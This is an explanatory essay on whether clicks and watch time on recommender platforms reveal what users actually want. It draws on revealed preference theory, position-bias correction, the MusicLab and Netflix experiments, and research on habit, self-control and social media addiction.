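A platform has a record of the twelve thumbnails it loaded for the woman with the dripping tap, but not of which ones she looked at or what options she had outside the app, such as calling her brother. Outside researchers often have even less information, because they may have her clicks without a record of what else was on the screen.

A more serious problem is that a recommender system changes each person's menu in response to what they click. If a man clicks on football every day, he may have a strong taste for it, or he may be clicking because each click fills his screen with more football. To separate the two explanations, somebody has to change his menu for reasons unrelated to him, preferably at random.

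Tastes can also shift within one evening. The woman wanted a tutorial only until she knew which washer to buy. Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school, argued in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* that an action shows what a person desired when acting. He objected that Samuelson's method of comparing one choice with the next works only if desires stay constant in between. People may also have no ranking to reveal. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, finds that modern versions of the theory escape some of Sen's criticism but still have trouble with such incomplete preferences. Someone with no idea which of two unfamiliar videos is better will still click on one, and the log will record it as the preferred video.

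The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who criticised the theory in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), later gave an example of how a menu can carry information. A guest would rather stay for tea with an acquaintance than go home, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. This violates Samuelson's rule, because tea was still available, but it is sensible because the guest has learned something about the host. Similarly, a viewer might skip a good video about back pain because the feed has placed it between two videos about miracle cures.

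Labels such as "recommended for you" are easier to handle, at least in principle. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, model a label as a bonus v(x) that is never negative, so an option x is worth u(x) without the label and u(x) + v(x) with it. The person picks the option worth most. If choices fit this model, an observer who sees enough choices with the labels in different places can still learn about the underlying ranking.

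The model can be tested, because it implies that removing the label from something a person didn't choose shouldn't change their choice. If a man picks film X while film Y has the label, and switches to film Z when Y loses it, a fixed bonus can't explain the switch. Averages over many viewers can also fail the test, though less obviously. Suppose 70% of viewers choose film A when nothing has a label, and 45% when either B or C has one. Each label alone draws 25% of all viewers away from A, so the two together should draw away at most 50%, leaving A with at least 20%. If only 10% still choose A, some viewers who would have chosen it with either label alone switched when both appeared, which a fixed bonus can't explain. These numbers are invented, but they show why a platform has to check that a standard allowance for its own recommendations fits viewers' choices before subtracting it.

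### Opposite tastes, identical clicks

Suppose Maya likes chess lessons best, then football clips, then pranks. Tom likes football clips best, then pranks, and finds chess lessons unbearable. For thirty evenings, an app offers each of them a choice between a football clip and a prank. Both click on the football clip every time.

Maya's and Tom's logs are identical, and they would stay identical after 3,000 evenings, because more choices from the same menu can't reveal a difference in preference for something it never includes. The logs correctly show that both prefer football to pranks, but not that a chess lesson would have been the best option for Maya and the worst for Tom. Including a chess lesson on the menu for a single evening would probably reveal that difference.

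Options are usually missing because a recommender has to leave out nearly everything. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and researchers, describes in *Beyond Engagement* how these systems select from thousands or millions of items. They usually work in stages. Suppose an app has ten million videos. A fast search first retrieves 500 candidates, mostly videos that resemble what this viewer has watched or that people with similar histories watched. A slower model predicts her reaction to each one and scores it. A last step removes near-duplicates, mixes the topics a little and puts twelve videos on the screen, about one in 830,000 of those available. If the fast search misses the chess lessons, the slower model never scores them, however accurate it is.

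Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, made the best-known complaint about such menus. In *How Technology is Hijacking Your Mind*, Harris (2016) describes a group of friends who want somewhere to carry on talking. They open Yelp, an app for finding local businesses, get a list of bars, and are soon comparing photographs of cocktails. They miss the park across the street, where a band is playing. Harris thinks people rarely ask what a menu leaves out or what its provider is trying to achieve.

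A video feed rarely offers the option of stopping for the night, practising the guitar, or watching a completely different kind of video. The viewer can do any of these, but she has to think of it herself, and autoplay may start the next video before she does. *Choices, Values, and Interfaces* (Psychology of Technology Institute, 2019) summarises a related argument by Joe Edelman, a designer and former chief technology officer of the travel site Couchsurfing. He argues that people go to YouTube to learn something, to feel connected or to be inspired, and that watch time reduces all these reasons to one number, which then determines what the menu contains.

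In a 2021 paper, Edelman describes engagement metrics as revealed preferences added together, and objects that a revealed preference takes the options as given. In the paper's main example, Janet takes a soul-crushing job because she has no other way to feed her children. Edelman says that Janet, if anything, prefers a better situation to choose from. In an earlier essay, *Choicemaking and the Interface* (2014), Edelman drew on economics and philosophy to work out what information people need to choose well, and concluded that current menus lead to choices that people regret and that isolate them.

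Whoever writes the menu decides what people can't easily pick, but Harris's slogan, "If You Control the Menu, You Control the Choices", goes too far. Nobody made Maya and Tom choose football over pranks, so their clicks are decent evidence that they prefer it. The missing chess lesson becomes a problem only when the platform concludes that Maya likes football best.

### Correcting for position

Even among the items on the menu, people see some far more often than others. The standard correction uses a simple model:

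chance of a click = chance of being seen × chance of a click once seen

Suppose one video sits in a top slot that people see 90% of the time, and gets clicks from 9% of its showings. Its appeal, meaning the chance of a click once seen, is 0.09 / 0.9, or 10%. Another video sits in a lower slot that people see 20% of the time, and gets clicks from 4% of its showings. Its appeal is 0.04 / 0.2, or 20%. The second video has twice the appeal of the first, even though its click rate is less than half as high.

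A platform can build this correction into its training data by weighting each click by one divided by the chance that the viewer saw the item. Over 1,000 showings each, the top video's 90 clicks, weighted by 1.11, count as 100, and the lower video's 40 clicks, weighted by 5, count as 200. These are the totals we would expect if everyone had seen both videos. The platform can estimate how often people see each slot by swapping items between slots at random. If the same videos get 4.5 times as many clicks in the top slot as in the lower one, people see the top slot 4.5 times as often, and the platform needs only that ratio to compare the two videos.

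The correction assumes that a slot affects only whether people notice an item. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) cites work by Thorsten Joachims and colleagues for the point that what a click means also depends on the item's rank and the options around it. If people click on the top item partly because they trust the platform to put the best one there, the correction leaves some of the slot's influence in the estimate.

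The correction also becomes less reliable as exposure falls. If people see a slot only once in 1,000 showings, a video there with an appeal of 20% will probably get no clicks in 1,000 showings, and the platform will estimate its appeal at zero. A single click would have a weight of 1,000 and raise the estimate to 100%. If the platform never shows the video, the model's equation becomes zero clicks equals zero times appeal, which is true for any appeal. Reweighting can therefore correct for a bad slot, but it can't show whether Maya would like chess videos.

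### How a small lead grows

The platform then uses people's clicks to decide what to show them next. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) describes a loop in which behaviour becomes data, an algorithm learns from the data and determines what people see, and what they see shapes their behaviour.

Suppose a music site has two equally good songs, and 10% of the people who notice each song download it. By luck, song A has six downloads and song B has four, so the site puts A on top. As before, 90 of every 100 visitors notice the top slot and 20 notice the second, so A gains nine downloads and B gains two. After 1,000 visitors, A has 96 downloads and B has 24. If the site's managers treated downloads as votes, they would conclude that listeners prefer A by four to one.

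MusicLab, an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, showed something similar with real listeners. About 14,000 people visited a website where they could play and download 48 songs by little-known bands. Some saw no information about other people's choices. The researchers assigned the rest to eight copies of the site, each showing its own running count of downloads. The songs were the same everywhere and the visitors differed only by chance, so if downloads had depended on taste alone, the same songs should have been the most downloaded in every copy.

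When visitors could see the download counts, a few songs dominated, and Lerman reports that a song's popularity varied widely between copies of the site. The effect was stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads. Lerman also says that quality, measured by the choices of people who saw no counts, predicted popularity poorly. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, however, found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, though almost any result was possible for the rest. Popularity data from a site like this can therefore help to identify an awful song, but it is a poor guide to which of many decent songs people like most.

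### People who don't yet know what they like

So far we have assumed that Maya knows she likes chess lessons. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) drop this assumption in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*. In their mathematical model, a consumer has fixed tastes but has to learn them from experience, and a provider chooses which experiences to offer. After each experience, she compares how much she enjoyed it with how much she expected to, and revises her estimates of her tastes if the two differ.

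Viewers can have trouble learning what they like because experiences come in bundles. Suppose a viewer watches cooking programmes with a charming presenter. The cooking is worth 2 to her and the presenter 6, but she believes the cooking is worth 5 and the presenter 3. She expects a total of 8 and gets 8 on average. Her two mistakes cancel out, so nothing systematically surprises her, and she could watch a hundred more episodes without learning that she doesn't much care for cooking. One cooking video with a presenter she feels neutral about would give her 2 when she expected 5.

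A provider who knew her mistakes could pick bundles that keep them in place. Della Lena and colleagues also consider a provider who knows nothing about her tastes or her estimates. That provider could slow her learning most by continuing to offer the popular combinations that already dominate her history, and speed it up most by offering combinations that break the usual pattern, such as the cooking without the presenter. A recommender that repeats whatever was popular will tend to slow learning even if the platform doesn't intend it.

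This theory assumes an idealised consumer who remembers every experience and does the statistics perfectly, so we can't use it to estimate how much real viewers misjudge their own tastes. It does show that Samuelson's method can fail to identify a person's tastes even when they are stable. In the model, the viewer's tastes never change and her clicks on cooking programmes are sincere and perfectly consistent, but they still give the wrong impression of what she enjoys.

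### An experiment with Netflix's menu

A platform can find out how much menus matter by giving similar people different ones. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on about 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One randomly chosen group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. Both groups could also search for titles.

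Aridor and colleagues defined hits as the top 5% of titles by number of plays, and the long tail as the bottom 50%. They expected the improvements to help moderately popular titles. When a recommender has too little data to tell who would enjoy a less famous film, it tends to recommend a hit instead. A better recommender needs less data to find the film's audience.

Recommendations shifted from the hits towards moderately popular titles, and so did viewing. A standard index of concentration, the sum of every title's squared share, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Subscribers with the improved system also watched 0.37% more hours and 1.2% more distinct titles. Little changed for the least popular titles, perhaps because Netflix still had too little data on who might like them.

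So the older menu had made people look slightly keener on hits than they were. Without the improvements, some subscribers watched a hit, or nothing, when they would have watched something less famous if Netflix had recommended it. They could have searched for it but evidently didn't. The effect is small, but the experiment compared a very good recommender with the same recommender after two more months of work. The difference between a good menu and a bad one could be much larger. Aridor and colleagues, all of whom worked for Netflix during the project, say recommendations account for about 80% of viewing hours, though that figure seems to come from a 2015 paper.

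The results also offer some support for behavioural data. The system used plays, viewing times and ratings to predict what people would like. When its predictions improved, subscribers gave 0.57% more positive ratings and stayed with 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end of shorter ones). The proportion of plays that earned a positive rating fell slightly, perhaps because people were trying more titles. It is hard to see how Netflix could have used the logs to find more titles that people chose to rate highly if the logs contained only the effects of old menus.

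### Searching, subscribing and leaving

Every shop decides how to present its goods, and its customers' choices can still be informative. Supermarkets put milk at the back so that customers walk past everything else, yet economists learn a good deal from what people buy there. Edelman, though a critic, lists real advantages of revealed preference: it captures what people do when they face trade-offs, works for people who aren't eloquent or introspective, and avoids having somebody else decide what is good for them. But a supermarket shows every customer the same shelves, so an economist can compare two customers' choices knowing that their earlier purchases didn't rearrange the shop. A personal feed depends on what each user chose before, so it doesn't allow that comparison unless the platform randomises part of it.

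Users can also bypass the feed by searching, subscribing to a channel, or following a link from elsewhere. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues combined surveys of 1,181 Americans with records of their browsing in 2020, and found that a small group, mostly people who already had high levels of racial and gender resentment, accounted for most viewing of extremist and similar YouTube channels. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for the channels, and rarely followed them when they did. This is good evidence that many of those viewers wanted what they watched. The evidence is weaker for earlier years, because YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019 to promote such videos less, and some subscribers may have found the channels through the older system.

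However, people don't always take the other routes. Park's audit of a mobile news app covers 17,512 clicks from the first half of 2026. For 11,440 of them, the app had a personalised recommendation list for the same user on the same day. The clicked article was on that list 11.29% of the time, compared with 9.13% for a baseline based on everything the app recommended to anyone that day. Users had mostly turned to the app's other menus instead of finding their own news. Headline sections accounted for 65% of all clicks, and nearly all the rest came through category tabs, the home feed, newsroom pages and links inside other articles. Search, notifications and every other route together made up well under 1%.

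Park also compared clicks with the interests that users had selected in the app. For 77% of users, the category they clicked most was among those interests. The figure would have been 62% if Park had shuffled the interests among users, because so many people like the same few categories. The clicks are therefore some evidence of individual taste, but weaker evidence than the 77% suggests. The audit can't show that the recommendations caused any of the clicks, because the logs don't record whether a user saw the list before clicking, or at all.

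Finally, people can leave. Griffith (2016), in *Why Does the Consumer Internet Prey on Our Time?*, grants that those who dislike Facebook or Netflix are free not to use them, but adds that quitting can be impractical, for example when all your friends use the service. Harris argues that we should ask how much friction a choice involves, as well as whether it is available. His example is a newspaper subscription that readers could start online but cancel only by phone at certain hours. Closing a video app takes one swipe, so this kind of friction explains little about why someone watches one more video. But continuing to watch shows only that the app seemed better than the alternatives at hand that evening.

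How well a choice shows what a person wants depends on how they reached the video. If Maya searches for "chess lessons", she has named something she wants from a catalogue of millions, which is good evidence of her preference even though the platform ranks the results. Subscribing to a chess channel and returning to it regularly is stronger evidence. If she clicks on a football video on her home page, the click shows that she preferred it to the other eleven items there. But if she has never tried a chess lesson and has no idea that she would love one, she won't know to search for it, and a recommender that learned only from her clicks would have little basis for suggesting it.

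## Is heavy use a habit, an addiction or a preference?

Regular visits to a channel suggest that a person likes it, but people also return to things out of habit, or because they keep failing to stop. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each spend two hours an evening on the same video app. Ana looks forward to it and would choose to spend the same two hours on it next week. Ben opens the app whenever he sits down on the sofa and has never asked himself whether he would rather do something else. Carla decides every morning to watch for only half an hour, but doesn't manage to stop in the evening.

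The platform records the same watch time for all three. A researcher could start to tell them apart by asking each in the morning how long they would like to watch that night. Carla's answer would be well below her usual two hours, so she has a self-control problem. Ben would probably say two hours, but he would be predicting what he will do more than saying what he wants. Taking the app off his phone for a month and seeing whether he put it back would be more informative. Most heavy users presumably watch for a mixture of these reasons. Carla may have a sofa habit too, and enjoy the first half-hour as much as Ana does.

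### How an app becomes a habit

In psychology, "habit" means something narrower than frequent behavior. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, who study habits and social media, explain in USC Dornsife's *No, you are not addicted to your digital device* that people who use an app enough come to associate cues, such as an alert or the phone itself, with responses, such as logging on. At first Ben opened the app because he wanted to watch something. After a few hundred evenings, sitting down brings the app to mind, and he opens it with little or no thought.

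Anderson and Wood (2021) attribute habitual use to the rewards of using a site, which build the habit, and to the site's design, which supplies the cues that trigger it. Anderson and Wood (2023) include notifications, the app's layout and the main feed among the cues. Because these cues stay much the same from day to day, frequent users respond to them quickly and accurately, as a driver does to the pedals of a familiar car.

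If a habit no longer depends much on its rewards, people with strong habits should react less when the rewards change. Anderson and Wood tested this on people who post on Facebook and Instagram, and found that likes, comments and shares had less effect on frequent, habitual posters than on others (Medical Xpress, 2023). Getting 40 likes might encourage someone who rarely posts to post again the next day, while a habitual poster would have posted anyway.

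This weakens the link between how much people post and what they currently get out of posting. But frequent posters may have other reasons to ignore likes, such as keeping a public diary or promoting a shop. Scrolling may also work differently from posting, since a good video rewards the swipe immediately, whereas likes arrive later.

### What clinicians look for

Clinicians require more than frequent use to call something an addiction. Esther Rincón, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), lists three elements: tolerance (needing more to get the same effect), withdrawal and negative consequences. In Rincón's example, a person looks at social media in bed every night. This is a habit and not a problem in itself, but it starts to look like an addiction if missing a night makes the person restless, irritable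 or low.

*When time slows down*, a paper on how heavy users perceive time, notes that total time on social networks is not a reliable indicator of addiction, and that use may be a problem for one person but not for another who spends the same amount of time.

The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, does not list social media addiction. It does recognise gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, and the World Health Organization has listed gaming disorder since 2018, so neither organisation assumes that an addiction requires a drug. The omission leaves clinicians without agreed criteria for social media addiction, but it doesn't rule out that some users are ill. Rincón reports very serious cases in clinical practice, including children who fail at school. Patients rarely seek help for their use of Instagram itself. The digital problem usually appears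 alongside another, such as anxiety, depression or a substance addiction.

### Can an addiction be a sensible plan?

Economists define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem like Carla's, without any reference to illness. By habit formation they mean that using something now makes a person use more of it later, whether or not a cue is involved. Cigarettes have both properties.

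Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that a habit that strengthens with use is compatible with rational choice. In their theory of rational addiction, people know that consuming something today will increase their demand for it tomorrow, and they take this into account before they start. For example, a man considering a 60-episode drama knows he will find it hard to stop after five episodes, but he starts because he expects to enjoy the whole series. By episode 40 he is watching three a night, and he would still endorse the plan he began with.

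The theory has testable consequences. If such a person learns that cigarettes will cost more next year, he will cut down now, because a smaller habit will be cheaper to keep up. He also has no reason to lock his cigarettes away, since he smokes only when he plans to.

The main reply is that people give extra weight to whatever is immediate, a tendency called present bias. David Laibson's 1997 model of it remains the standard one. Leaving out ordinary impatience about the distant future, it values an action like this:

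value = benefit now + β × (later benefits − later costs)

Here β is a number between 0 and 1, and a lower β means a stronger bias. Suppose another hour of video at 11 p.m. gives Carla pleasure with a value of 5 and tiredness the next day with a value of −8, and her β is 0.5. When she plans her evening at noon, the pleasure and the tiredness are both in the future, so she values the hour at 0.5 × (5 − 8) = −1.5 and decides to stop at 11. At 11, the pleasure is immediate, so she values the hour at 5 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 and keeps watching. If her β were 1, she would value the hour at −3 both times and stop at 11.

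In this example, Carla judges both the pleasure and the tiredness correctly but weighs them differently at different times, so her late-night choice and her plan at noon reveal different preferences. If she knows this about herself, she might pay for something that holds her to the plan. Economists call this a commitment device, and the rational addict wouldn't want one.

### An experiment with payments and limits

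In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested for both parts of the economic definition in about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. They recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use, and had them install an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers call all of this social media, although people also use browsers for other things. At the start, participants used these apps on their phones for an average of 153 minutes a day.

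To detect habit formation, the researchers paid a randomly chosen quarter of the participants to use the apps less for three weeks. This worked out to $2.50 for each hour they gave up, to a maximum of $150. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with the control group.

People predictably used the apps less while they were paid to, but they also used them less after the payments stopped. The group that had been paid used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. Using less for a while had made people use less later. If use depended only on what people felt like doing that day, it should have gone straight back up when the payments ended. The researchers can't say exactly why it didn't. Cues to use the apps may have weakened, but people may also have learned that they didn't miss Facebook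 much, or lost touch with friends who had given them a reason to open it.

The payments also tested rational addiction, because the researchers announced them three weeks before they began. A rational addict would have started cutting down at once to make the paid weeks easier. According to the researchers' model, fully forward-looking people would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day during the wait. In the second half of the wait, when the effect should have been strongest, the actual reduction was about 2 minutes a day. Yet participants correctly predicted that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. They understood that the apps were habit-forming but hardly acted on that knowledge. This is evidence against Becker and Murphy's theory, although a payment of at most $150 gives people little reason to plan three weeks ahead.

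To detect self-control problems, the researchers gave a randomly chosen 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. A new limit took effect only the next day, so participants couldn't remove a limit on the day it applied. When time ran out, most people could extend the limit, some immediately and others after a delay of two, five or 20 minutes. One in five couldn't extend it at all.

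Setting a limit was optional and unpaid, but 89% of participants set one that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The researchers then offered participants repeated choices between keeping the tool for another three weeks and receiving various sums of money. Participants would give up $4.20 on average to keep it, with about 58% willing to give up something and 20% willing to give up more than $10.

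This is strong evidence that some people were using the apps more than they wanted to. They accepted a real obstacle and turned down money to keep it, which takes more commitment than saying "I should use my phone less" in a survey. Their choice is also a revealed preference, the kind of evidence platforms favour, and here the preference was for less use. The evidence is weaker on whether people wanted less screen time altogether, because about 12 of the 22 minutes moved to other apps on the same phone.

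Members of the control group also underestimated how much they would use the apps over the following weeks, by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just told them their recent average. So participants knew they had self-control problems, which is why they wanted limits, but they underestimated those problems.

Both interventions reduced behaviour that people associate with addiction, such as losing sleep because of the phone or using it for longer than intended. The payments also slightly improved a general index of well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration. Neither intervention had a statistically significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

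### How 22 minutes became 48

The experiment's best-known result is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. Participants cut their use by about half that much when they had the limits, and the difference comes from habit.

In the model, temptation adds a fixed amount to the appeal of each hour at the moment of use, a simpler version of Laibson's idea. The limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. The researchers assumed that the limits removed this temptation completely, so they counted all 24 minutes as its direct effect. The extra use also strengthens the habit, which leads to more use later, but a three-week test captures little of that later use.

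The researchers estimated the strength of the habit from how the effect of the payments faded, from 56 minutes to 19 and then to 12. By their estimate, an extra minute a day for three weeks adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three weeks after that, and less and less later, for a total of about half a minute. So if temptation disappeared for good and this directly cut use by 24 minutes a day, the weaker habit would cut it by another 12, which would lead to a further cut of 6, then 3, and so on. The total approaches 48 minutes, which is 31% of 153 minutes.

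The first 24 minutes come from a randomised experiment and the other 24 from extrapolation. If the model is right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as people's habits weakened. It shrank slightly instead, which is some evidence against the extrapolation. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that people may have lost motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to money. On the other hand, people could often extend their limits, so the limits probably didn't remove all temptation, and most of the researchers' alternative calculations gave larger figures. "About a third" is a reasonable estimate, but the experiment directly measured only the 16%.

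Averages also hide large differences between people. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief published in June 2026, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, 42% said they didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. The individual estimates depend on how strict each person's limits were, so someone who had a serious problem but didn't realise it, and therefore set no limits, would look like someone with no problem.

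The brief lists several reasons for caution. The experiment took place at the start of the pandemic, when people were at home and on their phones more than usual, although participants' answers about 2019 suggest that their self-control problems were much the same before. Short videos, which may be among the most engaging things on social media, have since become far more common. The participants were volunteers and not representative of American adults, but weighting the results to match the population made the estimated effect larger. The surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so simply offering the tool would probably have achieved less. Nobody in the study was under 18, and Allcott and colleagues think that younger people may form habits more easily and notice their self-control problems less, though they may also gain more from social media.

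Finally, a person can use an app too much and also get a lot of value from it. Carla could watch for 90 minutes longer than she planned and still be better off than if the app didn't exist.

### Do people mistake a habit for an addiction?

Anderson and Wood argue that most people who feel addicted to Instagram aren't. Nature Asia's *Psychology* (2025), a press release about their paper in *Scientific Reports*, describes a survey of 380 American users, roughly representative in age and sex. Of these, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, including 5% who substantially agreed. Only 2%, or about eight people, had symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction.

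The researchers suspect that journalism is partly responsible. They searched American news articles from November 2021 to November 2024 and found 4,383 that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". These counts show that journalists prefer the word "addiction", but not that readers got the idea from them. Some readers may instead have called themselves addicted because they kept failing to put the phone down.

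A second study tested whether the word "addiction" does harm. It divided 824 adult users into two groups and had one group reflect on their addiction to Instagram before answering questions about their use. These people felt less in control and blamed both themselves and the app more for their overuse. The study measured feelings, so we don't know whether they later used Instagram more than the others. Still, someone who believes the problem is an illness may not try the simple remedies for a habit, such as turning off notifications or leaving the phone in another room.

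The 2% figure has some weaknesses. The participants' average age was 44, and Natalia Martín-María, another psychologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, wants the study repeated with people aged 12 to 30. According to a comment in The Independent's report on the study, people who see constant checking as normal are less likely to regard it as an impairment, and a questionnaire about symptoms would miss those who don't.

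These findings seem to conflict with the brief by Allcott and colleagues, which concludes that many people are addicted to social media, but they rest on different definitions of addiction. In the brief's sample, 41% of people often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as a sign of severe addiction, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down. One such experience is a much lower bar than a cluster of symptoms, and the questions covered all phone use, not just social media. The researchers' economic definition of addiction also has no threshold for harm. Under that definition, a woman whose watching has become habitual and who regularly watches for 20 minutes longer than she planned is slightly addicted, though clinicians would consider her healthy.

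For interpreting engagement data, the economists' definition is more useful. A platform that wants to know whether its users want what they watch has to consider those 20 minutes, whether or not they are a clinical concern. By that definition, the 18% may not have been so mistaken. If they meant that they used Instagram more than they intended, a test for clinical symptoms can't show that they were wrong.

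Anderson and Wood don't deny that the apps are hard to resist. In Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*, Anderson tells people not to feel bad about struggling to control their use, because "It's designed that way."

Laboratory evidence also gives some support to doubts about the word "addiction". The incentive sensitisation theory of drug addiction holds that repeated use makes people want a drug more and more without liking it any better. Gunschera et al. (2026) looked for this pattern with TikTok by measuring how much effort people would make to get it. Wanting was no higher than expected in either of two experiments, one comparing TikTok with Netflix among 95 people and the other testing 235 people who varied in how addicted to TikTok they said they were. The researchers did find a gap between wanting and liking, but it arose because people liked TikTok less, and it was unrelated to how addicted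 they said they were.

This counts against one account of how heavy use develops in the brain, but not against self-control problems, since present bias doesn't require wanting to grow. The lower liking also weakens the case for treating watch time as a measure of enjoyment, because people made as much effort for something they enjoyed less.

### The *Lancet Psychiatry* commission

In November 2026 an international commission of experts published a report in *The Lancet Psychiatry* on what it calls problematic internet use. This may affect more than 10% of the world's population, the commission estimates, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Problematic internet use* (2026). The commission says individual vulnerability or weak self-control can't explain the problem alone. It wants governments to regulate design features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay, which it says reinforce excessive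 use.

The 10% covers compulsive shopping, gaming, some sexual behaviour and obsessive searching for medical information as well as social media, so it is a poor measure of how many people scroll through feeds they don't want. Studies also define and measure the problem in different ways, which makes the exact number hard to establish. The commission separates intensive but healthy use from use that damages daily life, relationships or work. Heavy use is also associated with anxiety, depression and poor sleep, but the commission says it isn't always clear whether heavy use causes these problems or results from them. Someone may scroll because she can't sleep, for example.

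José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, makes a more basic objection in SMC España's *Una comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet se considere un problema* (2026). He compares "problematic internet use" to "problematic use of the urban environment", because people do countless different things on the internet. On this view, compulsive gambling is a disorder wherever it happens, and grouping it with milder problems could make it seem trivial. He also complains that the commission left out prominent sceptics, reviewed the evidence selectively, and assumed from the start that an addiction model fits.

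Perales's complaint about the commission's membership matters because the report is a statement by experts, not a new study, and its authority depends a good deal on who wrote it. Its claim that design features contribute to heavy use has stronger support, since people watched less when an experiment turned off Netflix's autoplay. But the commission, like the Los Angeles jury, was concerned with harm, not with whether people wanted to watch.

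### Habit rather than preference?

Critics of engagement metrics often say that clicks and minutes reflect habit rather than preference. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues offers a way to check this, because their model can predict how much people would use the apps if habit formation, temptation or both disappeared. These are the predictions in minutes a day:

| | With habit formation | Without habit formation |
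|---|---|---|
| With temptation | 153 | 78 |
| Without temptation | 105 | 54 |

Habit explains a lot of use. Removing habit would cut total use by 75 minutes, compared with 48 for removing temptation. But even people with no self-control problem would use the apps for 105 minutes with habit formation and 54 without it. Habit accounts for that 51-minute difference, which people would still choose if they could decide in advance.

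The researchers say that habit formation may reflect learning or investment that benefits the user. Someone who follows a chess channel for a month understands more of each video and enjoys it more. Her past viewing increases her present viewing, but that doesn't make it unwanted. People would be sorry to lose plenty of their habits, such as reading the news over breakfast.

The critics can fairly answer that people may never have chosen the habit. Participants barely took habit formation into account when they decided how much to use the apps, so a man like Ben could drift into two hours a night without deciding he wanted an evening routine. The experiment couldn't measure whether the habit made people better or worse off. It would therefore be wrong to count all 51 minutes as use that people want on reflection, or to count them as unwanted just because they are habitual.

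People's behavior after the payments ended fits more than one explanation. By the last three weeks of the study, they had resumed 44 of the 56 minutes of use they had given up. The 12 minutes they didn't resume look like use they didn't miss once the habit had weakened. The other 44 could be use they valued or use they again failed to resist.

Engagement is therefore weaker evidence of preference when habit and self-control problems occur together. Temptation makes Carla watch more tonight than she planned. That strengthens her habit, so she is more likely to watch tomorrow, when she will face the same temptation again. Because she planned to watch for half an hour, we have a reason to call the extra time unwanted that we don't have in Ben's case.

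The same test can apply to an app feature. In their brief, Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it. A merely engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more time in future. Both kinds increase time spent, so a platform that compares only minutes in an A/B test would adopt either. It could learn more by asking people in the morning whether they want autoplay on that night, and then applying their choice.

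## If people would pay to keep an app, does that show they want it?

Asking people to choose in advance can also show how much an app is worth to them. Suppose a researcher offers a woman $50 to give up Instagram for the next four weeks. She decides when she isn't scrolling, and refusing costs her $50. Many people refuse offers like this, and their refusals are probably the best evidence that heavy users want the apps they use.

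### Putting a price on a free app

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Most social media is free, so the surplus is its whole value to users. Researchers estimate it by finding the smallest payment a person would accept to deactivate an account, usually for about a month.

People asked how much money they would need to quit an app have a reason to name a high figure if they want a bigger payment, but a procedure from 1964 removes that reason. Suppose Dev would give up Instagram for $60 or more. He names a figure, and a computer draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as his figure, he quits and receives the offer; otherwise he keeps Instagram and gets nothing. If he says $100 and the computer draws $80, he misses a deal he would have liked. If he says $30 and the computer draws $40, he has to quit for less than Instagram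 is worth to him. He therefore does best by saying $60. Researchers often replace the single figure with a series of choices between quitting for a stated sum and keeping the account.

Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, used both methods with 19,923 American users of four platforms. On average, a month's access was worth $101 on Facebook, $91 on Instagram, $87 on LinkedIn and $78 on X. They estimate that a single platform's surplus in the United States is between $53 billion and about $215 billion a year. The top figure is what a platform would produce if it had 177 million users who each valued it at $101 a month (101 × 12 × 177 million). In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues draw on this study and their own work to give a wider range, from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

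Aral and colleagues also found that people who spent more time on a platform put a higher value on it. We would expect this if time spent were a reasonable proxy for what people want.

However, people generally demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it, so a user who wants $91 to quit Instagram for a month might well refuse to pay $91 to keep using it for that month. Adding up the figures for different platforms would also be a mistake, because each figure assumes that the other platforms are still available.

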